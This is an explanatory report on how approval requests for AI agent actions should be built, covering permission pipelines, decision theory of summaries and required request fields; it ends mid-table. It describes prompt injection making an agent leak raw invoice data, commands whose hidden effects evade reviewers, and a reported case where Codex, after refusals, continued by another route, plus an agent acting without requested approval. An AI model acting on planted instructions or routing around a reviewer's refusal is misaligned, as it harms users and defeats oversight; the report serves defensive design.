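# Decision summaries for approving AI agent actions: what they must state, what they omit and how reviewers read them

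## What a person approves when an AI agent asks for permission

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. A language model decides what to do next, but it only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the recipient and attachment for an email. Ordinary software reads the message, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. A task can take anywhere from a few of these steps to dozens.

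The surrounding software can also keep an action log, a record of the tool calls and their effects. The agent does not write this log. The agent's self-report is its own account of what it did or is about to do, and it can be wrong in any way that the model can be wrong.

Many agents pause for a person's approval before making a tool call that deletes files, moves money or sends a message that can't be recalled. The agent sends an approval request to this person, the reviewer. The request is often only one line long, but a yes counts afterwards as agreement to the action.

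### From proposal to action

Claude Code, a coding agent, is a useful example because its maker, Anthropic, documents every step between a proposed tool call and its execution. The software first runs any hooks, which are small programs the operator has installed that can deny the call. It then checks deny rules, which block every matching call, even in the mode that skips most prompts. Next, it checks ask rules, which identify calls that always need confirmation. After that, it applies the permission mode, a general setting. One mode approves file edits, and another approves nearly everything. Allow rules then approve calls the user has cleared in advance. Only a call that none of these steps has settled is sent for a decision.

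Anthropic's example of a permission prompt is short. It shows the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. The user can answer yes, yes for this and all later commands of the same form, yes with a switch to "auto mode", or no. In auto mode, a classifier (another model) reviews actions in the person's place. The second answer, one line below the first, saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same code repository, so it can approve every later test run instead of just one. A user who refuses can type a reason for the agent, which then continues from there. The software enforces these rules, so telling the model to behave differently doesn't change what they permit.

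Approval in company software often takes longer, because the approver may be a manager in another office. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete tool call, including its parameters and a risk assessment, sends a request to the designated approver and suspends that line of work. The agent can do other things in the meantime. If the approver agrees, the system restores the saved call and resumes from the same point. If the approver refuses, the agent gets the reasons and can pass them on to the user.

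Reviewers see little of a task under any such scheme. Claude Code reads files in the working folder without asking, and in the mode that accepts edits it also writes them. The first request a reviewer sees in a long task may well be for its last step.

### The auditor's report

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". One of the documents the agent opens is a note from a vendor in which somebody has planted instructions. This is a prompt injection, which is text in a document that an agent treats as a command from its user. Following the planted instructions, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

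Every item shown in that request looks correct. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient whom the user named, and `report.csv` is an ordinary name for a report. A careful reviewer who checks each item will find nothing wrong and approve the email, which will send the auditor the data the user had said to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish cumulative violations from local ones, which a reviewer can recognise from the proposed call alone, such as a payment to a prohibited account. The invoice case is a cumulative violation. The send is harmful only in combination with the earlier step that filled the file and the restriction the user stated at the start, neither of which is part of the send.

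A designer could write the request as a one-line prompt, such as "Send report.csv to the auditor?", or add the exact technical details of the call. The one-line prompt is quick to read, but it omits the fact that the reviewer needs to decide. Adding the technical details wouldn't help, because the tool, the file name and the address are all correct.

The fact that decides whether to approve an action can be in the project's files as well as in the agent's earlier steps. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command, but what `clean` does depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. The command is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who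 sees its full, accurate text can't tell from it which will happen.

A full log contains the answer in the invoice case. One entry records that the agent selected raw rows, and a later one records that it wrote the file. But the reviewer has to notice these two entries among all the others, connect them to the attachment, and compare the result with an instruction from the beginning of the task. Logs also quickly get too long to read before approving an action. For one recorded command, a script that checks a project's dependencies, Wu and colleagues collected 165 kilobytes of system activity, most of it routine.

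Hossain and colleagues had volunteers judge requests under several interfaces, with 20 people assigned to each. Participants who saw a conventional short prompt approved 66 of 120 requests that broke the user's instructions. Those who saw the exact call, the original instruction and a complete chronological log still approved 39 of 120, even though reviewing was their only task. Their median decision took 38.6 seconds, compared with 16.3 seconds for the short prompt.

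A design between these two should present a decision unit, which is one approval request together with the facts a reviewer needs to answer it. In the invoice case, the reviewer needs the proposed send, the words "summary totals only", and the fact that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. These fit in two sentences, but writing them is difficult because the software has to pick the facts out of a record where nothing marked them as important at the time.

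### How products ask today

Approval requests are common in commercial agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They found runtime approval, their name for pausing an agent to ask a person, in 15 of the 21 systems, but only 5 of the 59 papers proposed a mechanism for it. Sixteen of the systems let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may touch, and 14 let them write rules.

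The 15 systems ask in quite different ways, and the research proposals and plugins widen the range further.

| Design choice | Range in the survey |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command or call (Claude Code, Manus); a bundle of related operations (IsolateGPT); a whole plan (ACE, Devin); a change to a file; wider access for the agent (Gemini CLI, Codex) |
| Grain | Each command; each tool call; each plan or checkpoint; a whole session; a grain that varies with estimated risk (RTBAS) |
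| When the agent pauses | Before every action; at the edge of a sandbox, a walled-off environment; at high estimated risk; on a match with a dangerous pattern; on the user's own rules; when the agent's confidence is low |
| Response options | Allow or deny; allow and remember; approve, edit or reject (LangChain); several tiers of permission; approve with comments |
| What the person sees | A bare question; the raw command; the command with an explanation of its risk; the file before and after; an outline of the plan; a summary that opens into detail |

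In practice, some combinations of the rows are more common than others. Most production systems ask about single commands, and Wang and colleagues observe that these requests give the least information, typically a raw command on one line. Requests to approve file changes and whole plans show more detail, but agents make them less often. "Allow and remember" was the most common response option in production, and each use expands what the agent can later do without asking.

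These counts come from public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, so they exclude any mechanism that a company has not disclosed. One researcher classified most of the material, and a second spot-checked the classifications. The overall pattern is probably reliable, but the exact figures date from April 2026, and products have changed since.

### Whether a person has to decide at all

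Wang and colleagues argue that leaving reviewers out cannot fully work, even if they review badly. Their best reason is that users leave part of their intent unstated. A request like "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files are off limits or how much risk is acceptable. Some of the missing information, such as who the user is and what they would mind, isn't written down, so even a more capable model couldn't read it. They cite experiments on software tasks in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised task success by up to 74%.

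An automated judge must read the text it judges, and an attacker may have written some of it, so a planted note that misled the agent could also mislead the judge.

Their appeal to industry practice is weaker. None of the 21 systems used what they call intent anchoring, where software checks each action against the user's original request without involving the user. They take this as validation of human involvement, but companies ship what is easy to build and explain. A few months later, in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Four of them relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time, yet language models had started to answer some of the requests. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the agent created an email draft without asking, and the user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex,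 OpenAI's coding agent, openly offered automatic review as an option that is off by default. Michael and Roesner also want users to keep control, but would rather have them set policies that ordinary code enforces, with far fewer interruptions.

Wu and colleagues go furthest in automating approval. They argue that asking a person about every command does not scale, partly because of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many similar requests. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the current state and then runs each proposed command in a sandbox. It condenses what happened into a report of a few kilobytes, which a language model compares with the user's task. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

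Caper was tested on 682 tasks in which a careless or misled agent would do a specific harm. That harm occurred in 6.7% of the tasks with Caper and 14.8% with the best of six existing systems. On a second set, where the danger was inside a tool that an innocent-looking command invoked, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Each dangerous task in that set had a harmless twin with the same command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins. This is good evidence that checking a command's observed effects works better than checking its text.

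The work by Wu and colleagues is weaker evidence that human reviewers are unnecessary. It assumes that the judging model is trustworthy, which Wang and colleagues dispute. The sandbox also has no outside network access, because restoring a saved copy cannot bring back something that has left the machine, such as an email to an auditor. The judge compares effects with the user's request, so it lacks any information the request leaves out.

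The invoice case does not fit the argument from unstated intent, because the user said "summary totals only". Software that knew where the contents of `report.csv` came from could refuse the send without asking anyone. If the user had instead written "send the auditor what she needs", inspecting the file would not settle whether raw rows were acceptable, and somebody would have to ask. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which software blocks what it can decide and people handle the cases where it lacks the evidence to decide. If products adopt this approach, reviewers will see fewer but harder requests, and a request that omits the deciding fact will do more damage.

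### Approval before an action and review after it

People approve an agent's actions before they run and also check its work once it is finished, and the two jobs are easy to confuse. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files, includes both. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that sorts actions before they run, using labels that developers give each type of action in advance: always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user first. Scrolling a page never is, so the system doesn't ask. Clicking a button might be, so a language model decides whether to ask the user. When the task is over, the user gets an answer and any files the agent produced, and can review the agent's actions step by step or ask follow-up questions.

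A reviewer can prevent a mistaken action by refusing it, but someone who finds the mistake in finished work can only try to repair it, which may be impossible for the auditor's email. Some systems let a person review finished work while it can still be refused. In YoloFS, which Wu and colleagues describe, the agent works on a staged version of the files, and a person reviews the accumulated changes before they become permanent. This approach works much better for files than for payments.

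Researchers have studied both people who check an agent's finished work and people who answer its approval requests, but the findings from one group apply only in part to the other. Someone checking finished work can see the result and take their time, while someone answering an approval request has a prediction of the result and is usually in the middle of doing something else. Both have to find the relevant fact in a record of what the agent did, so a study of finished work can show whether a layout helps people find it. Only a study of approvals can show whether they would stop the action in time.

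## When a summary can safely replace the full record

A reviewer who has read an action log, however long, can only answer yes or no. A summary can therefore safely omit nearly all of the log, as long as it leads the reviewer to the same answer. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, provides a way to test whether a summary meets this condition and to measure how much a missing fact worsens the decision.

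### The approval threshold

Let *b* be the benefit from approving an acceptable action and *c* the cost of approving a harmful one. Refusing counts as zero either way. If the action is harmful with probability *p*, approving it is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc* on average, which is above zero when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*)

The fraction on the right is the approval threshold, the probability of harm above which the reviewer should refuse an action. If a harmful action does as much harm as an acceptable one does good, the threshold is 50%, and the reviewer should approve anything that is more likely to be fine than not. If it does 100 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%, and the reviewer should refuse an action with a 2% chance of being harmful.

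Medicine has had the same rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's version for a doctor who isn't sure of the diagnosis. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This formula gives the same threshold as the one for approving an agent's action if "has the disease" is replaced with "is acceptable" and "treat" with "approve".

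Doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds often look implausible compared with what they do in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute part of the gap to double counting, where the same event enters the calculation as both a probability and an outcome. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. If a company sets *c* as the average loss from sending a risky file, *c* already includes the chance of a leak. Multiplying *c* by that chance again makes the action look much safer than it is.

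A summary is decision-sufficient if it never changes which side of the threshold a case falls on, even if it changes the estimated probability of harm a good deal. If the full log puts the chance of harm at 0.01% and the summary leaves it at 0.5%, a reviewer with a threshold of 0.99% approves in both cases and loses nothing by reading only the summary. *Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) proves the general version while studying a different decision, the choice between ways of training a language model further. It shows that extra information has value exactly when no rule that uses only the summary would choose the best action every time.

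### What one field is worth

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 approval requests, of which 20 are harmful, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 100. A reviewer who knows only these totals has to treat every request as 2% likely to be harmful, which is about twice the threshold. Approving everything would yield 980 − 2,000 = −1,020, so the best policy is to refuse everything, which yields 0.

Now suppose each request has one more field, which states whether the file descends from raw invoice rows. The field flags 18 of the 20 harmful requests and 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. About 27% of the flagged requests are harmful, so the reviewer refuses all of them. Only 2 of the 933 unflagged requests (0.21%) are harmful, so the reviewer approves all of those, which yields 931 − 200 = 731. With full knowledge, the reviewer would approve only the 980 acceptable requests and get 980. The field is therefore worth 731,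 and everything else in the log is worth at most another 249.

Wang gives a formula that shows where the missing 249 comes from. For each group of requests that look the same to the reviewer, it compares the total gains from requests that full information would favour approving with the total losses from those it would favour refusing. The smaller total is the value lost by treating the whole group alike. Unflagged requests have gains of 931 and losses of 200, so 200 is lost. Flagged requests have gains of 49 and losses of 1,800, so 49 is lost.

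The reviewer gives the wrong answer to 51 requests, and two of them account for 200 of the 249. An error rate is therefore a poor guide to safety. Wang proves that limiting how often a decision rule errs can't guarantee a positive value unless the severity of the errors is also limited. A company that claims its summaries mislead reviewers in fewer than 1% of cases has left out how bad those errors can be, which is more important.

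Reviewers can also open the log before answering. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) analyzes the equivalent choice in medicine, where a doctor can order a test. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. Suppose opening the log lowers the total value by 0.3 per request and always settles the question. Opening it for the 933 unflagged requests would subtract about 280 to avoid losses of 200, so it isn't worth doing. Opening it for the 67 flagged ones would subtract about 20 and recover 49. The best policy is to approve the unflagged requests on the summary alone and read the log for the rest, which raises the total to 760. Part of the field's value comes from showing the reviewer which parts of the record to read.

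### Sufficient for one decision or for all of them

Statisticians had a stricter idea of a safe summary long before anyone applied it to software. To estimate how biased a coin is from 100 tosses, it is enough to know the number of heads. The order in which they came up adds nothing, because once the total is known, every order is equally likely whatever the bias. A summary with this property is a sufficient statistic. Lehmann and Scheffe (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, describe its purpose as reducing the complexity of a problem "without losing information of value". They also show that for any statistical test that uses the full data, there is a test that uses only the sufficient statistic and performs identically. (It may need to include a random draw.)

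More than one summary of the same data can be sufficient. The full list of tosses is sufficient, and so is the number of heads in each half. Lehmann and Scheffe call a sufficient statistic minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, which means it leaves out as much as possible while remaining sufficient. The total number of heads is minimal. It can be computed, for example, from the full list or by adding the counts for the two halves.

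Neither definition involves gains or losses, so a sufficient statistic is safe for every decision that depends on the coin's bias. Decision sufficiency is a weaker requirement because it concerns only one choice with one set of gains and losses. Someone who will bet on heads only if the coin favours heads doesn't need the exact total.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if it lets any decision-maker, whatever their possible actions and losses, do at least as well as the other would. He compared this with whether someone who has the first source could imitate the second by adding random noise, without knowing the truth. For example, anyone with a sharp photograph can blur it to imitate a blurred copy. Blackwell proved that a source that can be used to imitate another in this way is always more informative. He proved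 the converse only for two possible states of the world, and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he reported that Sherman and Stein had proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and he removed that restriction.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the same ordering in terms of the probabilities people end up with. A more informative source spreads these probabilities further apart around the same average. In the example, every request starts at 2%. The origin field lowers 933 requests to 0.21% and raises 67 to 27%, and the average is still 2%.

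If a program writes a summary from the log alone, the summary is a degraded copy of the log in Blackwell's sense. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates the result that such degradation can lower the expected value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. An ideal reader would therefore have no reason to prefer the summary. The case for a summary must rest on how well it serves a particular decision or on the limits of actual readers.

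### Different costs make different facts decisive

A second field for the same 1,000 requests states whether the recipient is outside the company. It flags all 20 harmful requests, but also 500 acceptable ones. The table shows the best achievable value with each field alone for different losses from approving a harmful request, with *b* fixed at 1.

| Cost *c* | Threshold | No facts | Origin field | Recipient field | Full knowledge |
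|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 960 | 960 | 960 | 980 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 780 | 911 | 780 | 980 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0 | 731 | 480 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0 | 0 | 480 | 980 |

At a cost of 1, neither field changes any decision. At 10 or 100, the origin field is more useful than the recipient field. At 1,000, the origin field is useless by itself, because the requests it doesn't flag still have a 0.21% chance of being harmful, which is above the threshold at that cost. The recipient field still lets 480 safe requests through.

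Blackwell's 1953 paper explains why the ranking can reverse. When there are only two states, such as harmful and acceptable, the two error rates are enough to compare two sources. The origin field misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, while the recipient field misses none and wrongly flags 51%. Adding noise to either field can't reproduce the other, so neither is better for everybody. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) draws the same conclusion about medical classification. When neither source dominates the other in Blackwell's sense, no ranking holds in every context, and moving the threshold for intervention can change which information is more valuable.

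No summary is minimal for every reviewer. For a reviewer with fixed values of *b* and *c*, the smallest decision-sufficient summary is a single yes or no, and a reviewer with a different *c* needs a different one. One summary could serve both by giving the exact probability of harm, since Blackwell showed that a suitable set of probabilities can replace any source without loss. But that is more than either reviewer needs, and action logs don't include a trustworthy probability.

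Two people can also disagree about *c* without either being wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of a treatment by a factor for how heavily the patient weighs that harm against the disease, so two patients with identical test results can rightly choose differently. Likewise, a freelancer sending her own sales figures and a bank employee sending a customer's figures can rightly decide differently about the same command from their agents.

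Length and wording are bad measures of a summary. "The attachment contains summary totals" and "the attachment contains invoice rows" share most of their words, but in the auditor's case they lead to opposite answers. A longer summary could give the file's name, size, format and creation time and still omit the one fact the auditor's case depends on, which is whether the file contains totals or invoice rows.

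*Decision-Focused Summarization* (2021) tested whether a summary could replace the full text by having a model make a prediction from ten reviews, and again from a summary of them. A summary was faithful if the two predictions were close. Standard summarisers, which ignored the prediction, did about as well as random selection. Methods that selected the text that seemed to have influenced the model did worse, with average squared errors of roughly 0.44 and 0.54. Selecting text specifically to preserve the prediction brought the error below 0.05. The summarisers are old and the decision-maker was a model, so the exact gap is weak evidence about current agents. But the same method is well suited to checking summaries of an agent's work, by comparing the decisions people make from the summary with those they make from the full facts.

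### When two actions look the same

Some approval records don't contain enough information for a reviewer to make the right decision, however carefully they read them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Agent Approval Laundering* for any rule based only on the record. Their example is `npm install`, a command that installs packages of JavaScript code. A package can include a script that runs automatically after installation. Suppose a company's policy permits installations that only start a program, but requires a further check for those that also change files. An attacker who controls the script can make it change files without altering the command in the approval record.

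Suppose two requests have identical records, but the first should be approved and the second should not. A rule that uses only the record gets the same input for both, so it must approve both with the same probability, *r*. Getting the first right every time requires *r* = 1 and getting the second right every time requires *r* = 0, so no such rule can guarantee the right answer to both.

Approving at random doesn't help. A rule that approves with probability *r* is right about the first request, which should be approved, with probability *r* and about the second, which should be refused, with probability 1 − *r*, so any improvement on one is an equal loss on the other. A more capable model or a more careful person wouldn't help either, unless they have information from outside the record that differs between the two cases. The command `make clean && make` produces this kind of pair because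 its effect depends on the project.

The result rules out a guarantee, but good performance is still possible. If a command were destructive in only one project out of 100,000, approving it blindly would be the best policy at *c* = 100. The result's practical importance depends on how often such pairs occur and how serious a wrong answer is. Zhang and colleagues found gaps of this kind in the records of real coding tools. Their remedy is to add information that distinguishes the two cases before the decision. If none is available, the system can list every effect that either case might have, ask for another decision, refuse, or confine the action so that the uncertain effects can't do damage.

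### Unknown probabilities

The figure of 2% harmful requests was invented, and a real reviewer wouldn't know the true one. Part of the theory still holds without it. Blackwell's 1951 paper proves that the ranking of sources is the same for people who minimise their worst expected loss, which requires no probability for each state, as for people who minimise an average. *Informativeness of Experiments for min max and max min Decision Rules* (2011) also extends the theorem to worst-case rules. A more informative source is therefore still better when nobody knows how common harm is, though this doesn't determine how cautious a reviewer should be.

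A company can also choose the right policy with only a rough idea of what share of requests is harmful. If *c* stays at 100 and the origin field still misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 5% of acceptable ones, approving unflagged requests and refusing flagged ones is the best policy whenever the harmful share is between about 0.06% and 8.7%. The company could underestimate that share by a factor of four and still have the right policy.

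Assuming that the field's own error rates are stable is less safe, because they come from past requests and an attacker can look for whatever the field misses. If attackers got half of the 20 harmful requests past it, the unflagged group would contain 10 harmful requests and 931 acceptable ones. Approving that group would yield 931 − 1,000 = −69. The best policy would again be to refuse everything, so the field would add no value even though it still flagged the other half of the harmful requests.

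### Risks nobody listed

A summary's fields cover only the risks that somebody thought to describe. Zhang and colleagues measure whether records cover the effects of an action using six categories: programs started, files changed, changes to the working environment, network use, containers (isolated environments for running software), and calls to external tools through MCP, a standard protocol. They leave destination, intent, severity and credentials to other rules. A record can be complete in all six categories and still fail in the auditor's case, because emailing summary totals and emailing raw rows both count as network use.

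Testing has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues note that a single run with an unrecorded effect proves a record incomplete, but finding no such effect in a run doesn't prove it complete. Similarly, the 249 in the worked example is the most that the rest of the log could add for the 20 kinds of harm already counted. If requests also carry a kind of harm outside those 20, the calculation can't show which log entry would reveal it.

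A summary that supports the right decision now can also erase distinctions that matter after the chosen action, as Wang shows. In the invoice case, the agent writes raw rows to `report.csv` on the user's own machine, so "write a report file" may be enough to approve that step. If the agent then tries to email the file, the decision depends on what the file contains. Software that kept only the earlier summary would have lost that information, so the underlying record has to be kept even when nobody needs to read it yet.

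### Reviewers with limited attention

Blackwell's ranking assumes that reading takes no effort. For an ideal reader, the complete log is never worse than a summary of it. But the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved about a third of the violating requests even with the complete log in front of them. In economics, models of rational inattention describe people who can't take in everything and choose what to examine by weighing its likely value against the effort.

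*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models an adviser who cares about the quality of a reader's decision but not about the reader's effort. Full information is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue to consider. When there are several, the adviser can do better by withholding some information so that the reader attends to the rest. An approval request usually involves several issues, such as the recipient, the contents and whether the action is reversible, so the result supports leaving some information out. However, it depends on the adviser's good intentions. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) shows that a provider with its own interests may deliberately overload the reader to conceal something, and suggests rules on the format of disclosures as well as their content.

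A short summary can also do harm by stopping the reviewer from looking further. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives advice from an AI system, decides how much effort to put into finding out more, and then acts. They judge the result by the quality of the action, ignoring the effort. Accurate advice can make the average decision worse when there are three possible states of the world, but never when there are only two.

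In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition that treatment helps slightly, a 60% chance of one that treatment makes worse, and a 10% chance of a severe one that treatment helps a lot. Without advice, the doctor finds tests worth ordering. Advice can make the answer seem clear enough that the doctor skips them, even though testing would have led to better treatment on average than the advice does.

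Chen and colleagues also show that, wherever harmful advice is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. They find that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions too. So an accurate, easy-to-read summary might lead to worse decisions than no summary if reviewers would otherwise have opened the log.

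These proofs establish that the harm can occur, but not how often. The reassuring result for two states can also easily fail in practice, because it assumes a person who knows how reliable the advice is and updates perfectly. It also doesn't cover a reviewer who distinguishes harmless, reversible and irreversible actions, since those are three states.

### What only the reviewer knows

Reviewers know things that aren't in any log. Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier's invoice that the reviewer already paid by phone yesterday. The software that writes the request omits the invoice number because invoice numbers have never helped predict which payments were harmful. With the number, the reviewer would have recognized the invoice and avoided paying it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the value of an AI system's information to a person usually has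 to be measured jointly with what the person already has. The 731 in the worked example is a standalone value, so a field that scored zero on that measure could still be the one a particular reviewer needs.

In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) extend Blackwell's ranking to people who have other sources of information. For one source to be more valuable than another whatever the person wants and whatever else they know, it must meet a strict condition. Every message from it must either reveal the true state or contain everything the other source's message would have told the person.

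In an approval request, a summary can replace the log for every possible reviewer only if, in each case, it either settles whether the action is acceptable or lets the reviewer reconstruct the log's contents. Few short summaries allow that reconstruction. A summary can settle acceptability when the user's instruction is explicit, for example when the user asked for "summary totals only" and the attachment is full of raw rows. When acceptability depends on what the reviewer knows, the software can't reliably determine which details are safe to omit, so the reviewer needs a way to open the log entries behind the summary.

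## What an approval request must state

Nine kinds of fact can change a reviewer's decision on an approval request, and leaving out any of them makes a particular mistake more likely. Few requests need all nine. A request to reformat a file with a full version history needs only a line or two, while a request to pay a new supplier needs most of them.

### The user's restriction and the exact action

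A request should quote any restriction the user set that bears on the action, so that the reviewer doesn't approve something the user has already ruled out. In the auditor's case, the quotation would be "summary totals only". Hossain and colleagues recommend the exact words so that reviewers compare the action with what they asked for rather than with their memory of it. Paraphrasing is risky because the agent may have misread the restriction. If the user wrote "don't contact customers before Friday's announcement" and the request has "customer announcement due Friday", the restriction is missing and the reviewer can't tell that from the screen. If the user set no relevant restriction, the request should state that too, because otherwise the reviewer can't tell whether the agent left one out.

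An approval request must state the exact action, including its target and amount, so that the reviewer doesn't approve the right kind of action on the wrong target or for the wrong amount. "Refund the customer" could mean $48 or $4,800. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about requests, 31.8% said they check the file named in a request and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

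In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw the exact call but no log approved 52 of the 120 violating requests, 14 fewer than those who saw the short prompt. They approved almost as many acceptable requests (108 against 110), and their median decision took seven seconds longer. The group with the complete log did better still, but it also saw the user's restriction, so the study can't show how much quoting the restriction contributed. The groups were small, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The details shown must also match the call that eventually runs, and ensuring that they do takes separate technical measures.

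### Effects and recovery

Even an exact call, such as `make clean && make`, can leave its effects unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them approval prompts showed commands instead of their effects on the files. A request that lists what will change and whom it affects keeps reviewers from approving a familiar command with an unfamiliar effect. "Update the sharing settings" and "give 340 contractors access to the salary folder" can describe the same call. Naming the people affected matters because reviewers can accept a risk to their own files but often have no right to accept one for somebody else. If an effect depends on several earlier steps, the software has to combine them into one statement.

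Stating whether and how an action can be undone helps reviewers avoid two mistakes: approving a permanent loss as if it were temporary, and refusing a harmless step because the word "delete" looks alarming. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents were less willing to permit deletions than other actions, and 23.4% would never permit them. Yet one interviewee who was wary of deletions also relied on backups and version history to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues advise tool makers to show how recovery works as well as whether it is possible. The method matters because "reversible" might mean one click, or a day's work by an administrator with some of the data lost.

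Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the documentation for a tool that manages agents, describes a card with an undo procedure for each type of tool. The software adds an "irreversible" marker when it detects certain operations, including the database commands DROP and DELETE, which remove whole tables or rows. The marker appears whether or not the table has a tested backup. A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed one, but a reviewer who often sees the marker on recoverable deletions may stop believing it.

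### The source of the instruction and what nobody has checked

An approval request must state where the requested action came from, because a reviewer who assumes that every step serves the task they set may approve something a stranger asked for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) lists the possible sources: the user, a third party, another agent, or a skill file (a set of instructions for agents) from an untrusted code repository. If an agent proposes to change a supplier's bank details because of an email, the reviewer needs to know about the email so they can phone the supplier to check.

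Software can rarely identify the exact sentence that prompted a model to act, but it can record what the agent read. A request could therefore include the statement "You did not ask for this step. The agent proposed it after opening an email from outside the company." Reviewers would probably use this information, since 67.3% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

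A request should also state specifically what is missing, because reviewers can easily mistake the absence of a warning for an all-clear. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built can return "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record of where the data came from is incomplete, instead of treating the gap as safe or as a violation. In a request, "Nobody has checked whether the attachment contains personal data" gives the reviewer something to check, whereas "This action may carry risks" applies equally to every request and so can't help anyone tell a bad one from a good one.

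### Alternatives, refusal and silence

A reviewer who can only answer yes or no may approve a mediocre plan because refusing it would leave the problem unsolved. *The Decision Packet* (2026), an essay about a web page that collects agents' questions for a reviewer to answer in one sitting, gives the example of an emergency switch for stopping payments. The switch looks abandoned because it is normally off. Asking "Remove the unused switch?" would hide the better answers, so the page offers three options: keep it with a named owner, keep it and schedule a drill, or remove it.

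Reviewers also need to know what happens if they refuse. Otherwise, they may approve a step they dislike because they wrongly believe that refusing will end the whole task, or refuse a step they would have accepted if they had known about a deadline.

It can also be unclear how much a refusal covers. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish a ban on reading a passwords file from a ban on doing anything that requires the password.

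An approval request should state what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer, because systems handle this differently. Otherwise, a reviewer who assumes that no answer means no could return to find the action finished. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for people who build agents, recommends that high-risk requests make clear that the agent will wait for an answer. For medium-risk actions, the user instead gets a notification and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel before the action becomes final. The handbook's sample program waits five minutes for approval to send an email, skips the email if no approval comes, and then tells the user that it has completed the research. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe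 default if no one answers.

### How long an approval lasts

Approving one action can also permit others. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the entire workspace, and it changed other projects too. Wang and colleagues describe how approving some prompts in Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, grants this kind of wider access. A reviewer used to approving single commands could easily answer these prompts the same way. "This payment only" and "all payments to this supplier up to $500 until Friday" are both reasonable approvals, so the request must make clear which one the reviewer is giving.

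The facts behind an approval can also change before the agent acts on it. An agent might get permission in the morning to buy a ticket at one price, then buy it in the evening at another. Bernstein sets a deadline on each card, and its software rejects late approvals, even if the chat window still shows a working button. *The Decision Packet* has no deadline, but it ties each set of answers to one version of the questions. If the agent changes a target or a consequence, the old answers no longer count.

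### Four published designs

The table compares what a request contains in each of these designs. It also includes the agent's reason and recommendation, which aren't among the nine facts because they are the agent's opinion.

| Field | Roitman | Bernstein | *The Decision Packet* | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's restriction, quoted | None | None | None | None |
| Exact action, target and amount | Plain summary; details open for editing | Tool name and a digest (a coded fingerprint) of the details | Item in the reader's own language | Action description |
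| Effects and people affected | No separate field | Score for how far damage could spread, with reasons | Consequence of accepting | Impact assessment |
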